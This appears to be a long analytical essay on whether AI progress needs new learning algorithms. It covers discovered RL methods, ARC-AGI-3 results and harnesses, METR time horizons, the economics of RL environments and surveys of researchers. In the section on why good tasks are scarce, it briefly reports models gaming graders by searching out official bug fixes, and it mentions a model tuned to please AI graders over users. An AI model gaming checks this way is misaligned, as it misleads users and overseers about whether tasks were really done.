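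Variety helped here too. Agents that practised on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size with a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks where they were weakest, and the larger of two networks benefited more. But most random tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn much from, and choosing tasks at the edge of its ability worked much better than choosing at random. Architecture was again essential. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt at all, but adding an attention mechanism recovered most of the transformer's performance.

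AdA's most informative failure was on a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This situation is extremely rare in XLand, so even a pool of billions of tasks covered too narrow a range of ideas for AdA to learn to handle it.

### What people still had to design

In each of these experiments, people chose the outer training method, the network and the reward. DiscoRL sets its own targets, but its agents still move towards them by ordinary gradient descent with a hand-designed optimiser, and DiscoRL can't discover a replacement for that process. AdA also trained with an existing RL algorithm and learned a new way to learn within it. Neither search might be able to find a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects. Researchers have begun to search more widely. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language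 Models* (2026), for example, uses language models to rewrite update rules.

The discovered rules have mostly trained agents for games and simulated robots, and the learning inside networks with fixed weights was on small, well-defined problems. These experiments therefore show that varied tasks can produce a learning algorithm, but not that they can produce one better than the methods behind current language models. They also don't fully separate the effect of new tasks from the effect of more training. Gaspard proposes testing this by running discovery twice for the same number of steps, once on a fixed set of games and once with a steady supply of new ones.

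Time is the harder obstacle, because the outer process can judge a way of learning only by letting a learner use it and seeing how well it does. That takes minutes in XLand, but learning a job takes months. A laboratory that wanted a model to learn new jobs as people do might need thousands of simulated jobs, each long and realistic enough that the model is rewarded in its tenth week for what it learned in its first. The problem of the missing algorithm would then become one of building enough environments. That might be feasible if the number required grew as slowly as it did in the regression experiments, but nobody appears to have measured this for anything resembling office work.

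## What current systems can and cannot learn on unfamiliar tasks

A general learner could pick up a task that nobody had trained it for, so the best way to see how far today's models fall short is to test them on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is the best-known attempt to build such tasks. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, although people can solve every game. By December one model had scored 100%, but only with memory software that the model's developer designed.

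### Games without instructions

At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). It must work out for itself which squares form an object, what each action does and how to win. Suppose one action moves a small blue block. By experimenting, a player might discover that touching a yellow shape turns the block yellow, and that the level ends when the block reaches a patch of its own colour. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from an earlier preview, each with 8 to 10 levels. Every new level added rules, so a player who understood the first level still had to keep learning.

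The two earlier ARC tests were static puzzles, with all the information in view. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the new abilities the games require. Written instructions would remove most of the exploration and give a model that has read thousands of rule books an advantage that has little to do with learning.

The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out how the scoring works. For each level a model completes:

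level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If a typical person needs 20 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 40 scores 25% and one that needs 200 scores 1%. A model scores zero on a level it never finishes, and it can't score more than 100% on a game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the typical person's count is the median among those who completed the level.

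Squaring makes weak results look weaker and later progress look more sudden. If a model finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 0.5% would mean it used 14 times as many actions as a person. A score of 30% would mean 1.8 times as many, and 63% would mean 1.3 times as many. In practice, models also lose points by getting stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

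The score counts only actions, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves without penalty. This makes the score a good measure of sample efficiency but a poor measure of cost. People earned $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or roughly $13 a game before bonuses. Running one model through the hidden test games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

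### The same model with a better memory

Progress was slow at first. Two models newer than the March leader, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then scores rose quickly. The figures for December come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's results:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
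|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two columns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. A model in the Standard harness is a bit like one of the saxophone students in Patel's analogy, who each have only the previous student's notes.

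For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With reasoning off, it scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both setups at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

In the Standard results, Astra oddly scored lower with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%), but it scored 62.7% with the maximum. This may be because a model that reasons privately for a short time writes less in its notes and then loses the reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

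The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months. Many news stories instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Sol's score roughly tripled when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed its history.

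Outside developers report similar effects with older models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize hasn't verified this result, and the score is inflated because Schema replayed low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the higher score. Strands Agents, which develops a competing harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%.

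Even if self-reported results are heavily discounted, the low scores of early 2026 clearly understated what the models could learn. The models failed partly because software discarded what they had worked out.

### What the rise in scores can and can't tell us

Memory software can't be the whole explanation, because models' scores in the Standard harness range from under 1% to 81%. The models themselves must have improved, at least at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded which coloured parts to lengthen or shorten, and in what order.

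More computation during the test explains little of these results. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its Standard score, but the total cost fell from $38,000 to $26,000, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. In the adapter, effort hardly changed the score. The public ARC-AGI-3 competition also supports this. According to Faisal, the winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%, even though entries have to run under tight computing limits. Computation during training could have mattered much more, but these scores don't measure it.

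ARC Prize keeps the scored games hidden, so a model can't remember their solutions, but practice on similar games is harder to rule out. A developer could generate thousands of grid games and train a model on them. This would probably help on the hidden games, just as practice on 256 kinds of puzzle helped small models with kinds they hadn't seen. In the earlier ARC tests, some models matched numbers to the right colours although the prompt never said which number stood for which colour, which suggests that ARC puzzles were in their training data.

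There is some evidence against very narrow tuning. One entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, so tricks that fit the public games don't necessarily carry over. A stronger check would replace the grid with sound, text or a robot arm while keeping the difficulty the same. A model that had mainly practised the format should then do much worse, while a general learner should need only a little longer.

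A better learning algorithm should waste fewer moves, and the drop since the 2025 preview is large. The best AI system in that preview was a small network that learned each game by reinforcement learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports its score as 12.58%, and the contest rules allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

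ARC Prize had predicted that a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. This counts against the broad claim that AI always needs vastly more practice than people. It doesn't address Patel's complaint that models don't improve over months on the job, because the test lasts for only one game.

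Astra also learned without changing its weights. In another harness, which lets the model run code, it faced a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. Programming is among the skills that laboratories train most heavily with graded tasks, and Astra used it to learn something else. This fits the view that practice in enough environments can teach a model a way to learn, though here the practice was mostly on code rather than on learning itself.

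In its analysis of the previous year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) thought that AGI still needed new ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, RL and alignment. That could include a new algorithm, more training compute or more practice material, and outsiders can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

The same problem affects any benchmark score. Suppose two models get the same score on a game about keys and doors because both solve it in 15 moves. One has practised hundreds of such games, while the other works out from scratch what a key does. An examiner could learn more by changing a rule halfway through, so that keys lock doors instead of opening them, and counting how many moves each model needs to recover. People also have some advantage from practice, because most of them have played video games before. A fair comparison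 between people and models therefore needs to consider how much relevant practice each has had, and for a frontier model only the developer could say.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day see Astra as the moment AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not make that claim. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation.

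### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Skilled people first do the tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. For each model it then fits a curve, a method it sets out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

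Here t is the time a person needs, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 8 hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

AI time horizons have grown very fast, but the measured rate depends on the tasks used. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

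The models then became too capable for the test to measure. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report, and by May METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, there is too little data to estimate where its success rate would start to fall. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

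A long task isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). The organisation is impressive, but the project may have required little new learning, because programmers have written a great deal about operating systems and plenty of the code is public.

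The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons are also misleading about ordinary work. Using data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong.

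Naam's data are closer to real work than any benchmark, but people tend to give better models harder and vaguer requests, which would bias the models' measured horizons downward. He also has little data from Anthropic.

### Work with a clear right answer and work without one

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Scores on office work are lower. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, the best score the Hindustan Times gives is 53.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts in a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. Because these tests differ in difficulty, the kinds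 of failure are more informative than the order of the scores.

The failures are clearest where a task needs judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI's Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

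Anthropic found something similar when teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Its report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how original a small variation was.

The simplest explanation is that RL works best where a program can check the answer, so models got good at those tasks first. GPT-6.2 Astra might show the side effects of RL. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would reward and poor at working out what the user wanted. Too much training against imperfect graders would be expected to cause this, but other faults in training could too, and the finding is an impression from users' feedback.

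Two other mechanisms would create much the same pattern. First, a model repairing software can run the tests as it works, notice a mistake and try again, while a model designing an evaluation gets no such signal. Models would therefore do better at software even if they had practised both equally. Second, textbooks and public code explain mathematics and programming step by step, but few people write down how they decided that a research idea wasn't worth pursuing. An experimenter could separate these causes by training a model with a grader and then testing it on the same kind of task with no way to check its work.

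Some results don't fit a simple rule that ability depends on the supply of graded tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says its skill extends to tasks it never explicitly trained on. It may have trained on related tasks, and success in a simulated robot task is easy to check. Still, if Anthropic's description is accurate, this is more transfer than the small models showed between text worlds.

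Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, gives two less formal examples in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked the model to impress his readers, and it made a film entirely in code that he thought matched the work of a human expert. The film had a twist ending, which no program can reliably score. He also asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this, so the model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how the lights and knob behaved, and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt. This task is close to ARC-AGI-3 in a real setting, although the model again relied on its skill with code. Mollick still found that it fell well behind people in important areas, and he calls the result "Jagged AGI".

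ARC-AGI-3 shows that a reliable grader isn't enough to make a task easy. Its grader was exact from the first day, yet models that were already excellent at mathematics scored almost nothing. Either the models lacked practice at exploring, or they could explore but poor memory held them back. Results with better harnesses suggest that memory was a large part of the problem.

### Learning over weeks of work

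None of these scores measures whether a model does a job better in its tenth week than in its first. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, since what a player learns on earlier levels helps on later ones, but its games are short. People in ARC Prize's tests got through about nine in 90 minutes. The operating system took eight days to build, but the finished product doesn't show whether the model worked better at the end than at the start.

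A direct test would give a model the same job for many weeks and compare it with a fresh copy that has no memory of the earlier ones:

learning gain = score with memory − score of a fresh copy on the same tasks

Suppose a model handles a company's invoices and improves from 60% correct in week one to 85% in week ten. If a copy without that experience gets 75% on the week-ten invoices, those invoices were easier, and experience added only 10 points. A new employee's improvement on the same invoices would show how large a gain to expect. Testers would also have to repeat some tasks from week one to check that the model hadn't forgotten its earlier skills.

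The comparison would help interpret results such as Epoch's. An employee knows why a colleague distrusts a data source and what readers complained about last time. If a model met the standard after reading a good record of such things, its main problem would be a lack of context. If it still failed, better memory software wouldn't be enough.

The winning paper in the 2026 ARC competition describes one way to build such a record. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code. This avoids the trouble Patel had with summaries, because nobody has to decide in advance what to keep. In a game, the useful entry is usually a few hundred moves back and looks much like the present situation. But after six months in an office, the useful entry might be one remark in a meeting, and the model would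 have to realise that there was something worth searching for.

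## What laboratories pay for and what researchers say is missing

Laboratories must decide what to buy long before anyone runs a ten-week test of on-the-job learning. Their budgets reflect what they expect to improve the next model. In surveys and interviews, researchers describe what they think will still be missing afterwards. Neither group thinks more compute is enough, but they disagree about whether adding better training environments and data would be.

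### What a practice task costs

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The environment is a separate expense. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) report that a working copy of a website such as a food delivery service costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product like the workplace chat program Slack can cost about $300,000.

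An expensive copy makes sense only if it supports many tasks. If each task costs $1,000 to make, a $300,000 copy brings the total cost per task to $2,000 with 300 tasks and $11,000 with 30. Laboratories can also reuse the same copy for later models.

Coding tasks can be much cheaper because public repositories already contain bugs and their fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic process that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. After some filtering, a language model works out how to install each project, and the software runs the project's tests. The process keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards and no other test breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the changes. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which would have cost between $5 million and $49 million to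 buy at $200 to $2,000 each.

Private records of work are harder to get. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their code. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work. The founder of one already profitable app was tempted to sell such records after a friend at DeepSeek suggested it.

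Much of the money goes to skilled people. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks and grade answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which relays a report by The Information. This revenue includes evaluations and other data as well as environments, so it doesn't measure the environment market alone. Mercor moved further into that market in July by buying Deeptune, which builds environments, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) adds that Mercor spends three times as much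 on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so its business needs a lot of compute as well as human experts.

### Why good tasks stay scarce

Barber and Denain's interviewees cared most about whether a high reward means that the model did the task. A model asked to repair a bug may find the official fix in a later version of the repository or search for it online. The grader then gives it full marks, and RL makes the model more likely to look for the answer next time. One founder said that closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

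A grader can also reject correct work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-repair problems, after checking 138 problems that models often failed. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions. The set is called "Verified" because people had already checked it once, so a private supplier working to a deadline is unlikely to do much better.

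Environments also fail in more ordinary ways. A researcher at one laboratory complained that suppliers had hastily used AI to copy websites, and that the copies had too many bugs to be useful. If a model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, so a careful supplier asks a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Experts may also let a language model do their work without telling the supplier. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise. One founder said that the difficulty of supervising them was the only thing keeping the company from earning more.

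Laboratories have become more careful buyers. By November 2026, according to 虎嗅网, they were calculating the return on their purchases, training models with and without the new data to see whether it helped, and blacklisting suppliers whose data was poor. An environment loses value as models improve and its tasks become too easy.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell Chinese laboratories about half a billion dollars of data, including environments. Some Chinese laboratories reportedly choose products that Anthropic and OpenAI have already bought, because they know those products work. An American laboratory can prevent this by paying four or five times as much for exclusive use. Laboratories would have little reason to copy a competitor's purchases if good environments were easy to recognise or make, which suggests that reliable tasks are scarcer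 than tasks in general.

### How much compute a task uses

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute that a laboratory spends on each task. They run Mechanize, which sells environments, so they would benefit if laboratories decided to pay more. Their estimate for about a year ahead has four parts:

1. The model produces 500,000 tokens per attempt. Frontier tasks already took about 100,000 in August 2025, and they expected this to grow fivefold in a year.
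2. The tokens cost $15 per million, which was the price of output from xAI's model Grok 4. One attempt therefore costs $7.50.
3. The model makes 64 attempts at the task, for a total of $480.
4. The laboratory uses the task in five training runs.

compute per task = 500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

With 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives $480. Erdil and colleagues conclude that a laboratory that saves money by accepting poor-quality tasks will waste much more on compute. They expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models by about August 2026. The prices Barber and Denain heard early that year were mostly lower.

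The second step is the most debatable, because a laboratory doesn't pay the public price for its own tokens. Erdil and colleagues use that price because compute that trains a model can't serve customers, so the laboratory gives up the revenue. This is reasonable if customers would buy all the spare capacity, and Anthropic does say that demand exceeds its available compute. But the cash cost can be far lower. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that margin, tokens priced at $2,400 would cost the laboratory about $360 to produce.

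Greenblatt assumed a much lower cost in his September 2025 post on RL scale-ups, between $0.10 and $1 for a long attempt, with 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. A reader pointed out that Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within that range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of each attempt. Greenblatt replied that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, often with less reasoning, and that public prices include a markup. He accepted that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks.

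Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, thought Greenblatt's total was 10 to 100 times too low. This reader imagined about 100 training steps with around 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts in all. That seems too high for one task, because a training step normally spreads its attempts over several tasks, but it could be right for an environment that supports many tasks.

| Assumptions | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Compute per task |
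|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, August 2025 | 320 | $1.50 | $480 |
| Mechanize, a year later | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Mechanize's attempts at Greenblatt's cost | 320 | $0.10–$1 | $32–$320 |
| Greenblatt | 100–1,000 | $0.10–$1 | $10–$1,000 |
| The second reader's attempts at Greenblatt's cost | 10,000 | $0.10–$1 | $1,000–$10,000 |

Under Mechanize's later estimate, the compute for a $1,000 task costs more than twice as much as the task itself. At Greenblatt's cost per attempt, the compute for 320 attempts costs at most a third as much as the task. Public information therefore can't show whether a typical task costs more than its compute.

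Greenblatt and Mechanize agree that it can be reasonable to spend roughly as much on a task as on the compute used to train on it. How much a laboratory should pay depends on how much more a model learns from a $1,000 task than from a $100 one, which neither measures. Erdil and colleagues expect laboratories to move away from tasks that a program generates in bulk. The RLVE experiments by Zeng and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since 400 of these cheap environments produced broad gains, although in small models and on short puzzles.

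### How the bill compares with the compute budget

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. At $100, each environment's budget would pay for about an hour of a software engineer's time.

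Barber and Denain compared the $1 billion with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026, about twice its 2025 spending. That would put spending on environments at about 5% of spending on research compute, but the comparison is between a budget one company was considering and a forecast for a larger company.

Anthropic's own spending gives a better comparison. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. That $5.93 billion is equivalent to almost $12 billion a year, of which $1 billion would be about 8%. The amount was larger relative to Anthropic's budget when the company discussed the plan. It spent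 $7.3 billion on infrastructure in all of 2025, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). None of these figures show whether Anthropic spent the billion.

OpenAI's forecast has also grown. The $19 billion figure for 2026 appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). A later Decoder article reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Part of the increase from $19 billion to $32 billion may come from a change in what the forecast counts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion on computing and $262 billion on everything else from 2026 to 2030. If purchased data counts as part of everything else, it can't be more than 23% of the total,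 because that share also includes salaries and all the company's other costs.

These budgets have no separate line for algorithms, which laboratories pay for partly through salaries. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI had set aside about $20 billion in extra stock through 2030 to keep leading researchers and engineers, while Meta was offering some of them more than $100 million each. One such offer would pay for 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each. Some of these people build data pipelines or computing systems, so not all the money is for new learning methods, but spending on this scale is hard to explain if good ideas no longer matter.

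Laboratories also spend part of their compute budgets on the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 include $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute.

### Why a small share can be misleading

Suppose a laboratory spends $95 million on RL compute and $5 million on tasks. Without the tasks, the laboratory would have nothing to train on, so they are as necessary as the compute. A sensible buyer divides the budget so that another dollar would bring the same improvement whether spent on compute or tasks. The resulting shares depend on prices and on how quickly the benefit of each input falls as the laboratory buys more, so they don't measure how much it would lose without either input.

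A shortage can keep spending low. If suppliers can make only 1,000 reliable tasks this quarter, a laboratory that wants 10,000 will buy 1,000 and spend the rest of its money elsewhere. Greenblatt expects companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute for a similar reason. They already have an industrial process for buying more compute, but it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly and still spend the money well.

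Spending is least reliable as a measure of value when it comes to algorithms. The transformer was probably the most valuable invention in language modelling in the last decade, yet anyone can use the published design for free. An algorithm that nobody has discovered has no price. Budgets are evidence that laboratories expect environments to help now, but not of what would still be missing if environments were plentiful.

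### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Greenblatt doubts that better environments will cause a jump in progress, because he thinks they already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The ordinary trend is made up of many advances that each seem like a big event to people inside a laboratory.

He considered the possibility that companies had neglected environments until recently. The people now building them would then have come from other work, and if that work was nearly as useful, moving them would make little difference to the overall rate of progress. Progress would jump only if environments were a much better use of effort than the work companies gave up, and he saw no good public evidence of that.

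He gives a similar answer to people who say that laboratories have been bungling their training runs. Fixing the mistakes might help as much as quadrupling compute, but he estimates that this would equal only about half a year of normal progress. A larger gain is hard to imagine, since a laboratory could always train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems.

Kourabi and Patel's account of OpenAI fits his argument. They write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If so, better tasks and more RL compute already accounted for much of the trend that people wanted them to beat. But we can't tell from one company's history how much of the improvement came from the tasks and how much from the compute, and other laboratories made different choices. Kourabi and Patel think Google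 used less than 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was still a leading model.

Greenblatt allows that a new method could cause a jump in progress. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, deep learning at scale and the pretraining of text generators. At that rate of roughly one per decade, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 26%. Two events are very little to base a rate on, and Greenblatt would accept anything from one in 7 years to one in 20, which puts the chance between 14% and 35%.

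### What surveys ask, and whom

The most cited survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which published it in March 2025 with a panel report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics and 475 people answered the survey between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Van der Weij notes in a forum post that 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies.

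The survey asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered all current approaches, though people often quote the result as a verdict on language models. It also left the meaning of scaling unclear. Someone who expects RL on a hundred times as many environments to produce AGI might call that scaling a current approach, or might call it something new. The result is good evidence that most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough, but it doesn't show that they thought AGI required a new learning algorithm.

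The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, working with explicit rules and statements. Those respondents seem to want a different kind of system. Cyc, which engineers filled with such statements by hand, is a discouraging precedent, but a program that checks a model's proofs is also symbolic and has been very useful in training.

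The panel's list of gaps includes long-term planning, continual learning and *episodic memory* (memory of particular past events). These closely resemble Patel's complaints about using models at work. The panel answered before most of the RL experiments and all of the ARC-AGI-3 results described earlier, so its answers are a poor guide to what its members would say now. University researchers also have a reason to hope that ideas matter more than scale, since few of them can afford a frontier training run.

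A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked more than 400 AI researchers about their own work. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra money and as a limit on which projects they pursued. They also gave up projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academic and industry researchers had similar concerns about compute, which is evidence that their answers don't simply reflect how many chips they have. But a researcher can be short of skilled colleagues on today's project and still think that AGI mainly needs more compute. The survey also predates the rush to buy RL environments.

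AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has used a third kind of question. It asked researchers to imagine the past decade with half as much of one input, such as compute, data, researcher effort or algorithmic progress, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. This is clearer than asking about "current approaches" because respondents consider one change at a time, but it only covers past progress. The estimates for different inputs don't have to add up to 100%. If AI needed both chips and text, halving either could have reduced progress by nearly half.

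### What five prominent researchers think

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the most confident of the five in current methods. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he compared RL with the early days of pretraining. Language models generalised poorly when their text came from a narrow source and much better once it came from all over the internet. He expects the same of RL as its tasks spread from mathematics and code to other work. On this view, Anthropic buys many kinds of task, such as filing expense reports, in the hope that the model will eventually be able to do new kinds without practising them. He also thought that models might do most valuable work without continual learning, and that continual learning might be solved fairly soon anyway.

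Anthropic sells these models and is about to sell its shares, so its chief executive has an obvious interest in the claim that its methods are nearly sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company can pursue that plan without believing that its current algorithm is final.

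Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a middle position in December 2025. He wanted to push scaling as far as possible, but thought AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. He said DeepMind divided its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas. This position suits a company with enough money to pursue both, and it is hard to prove wrong.

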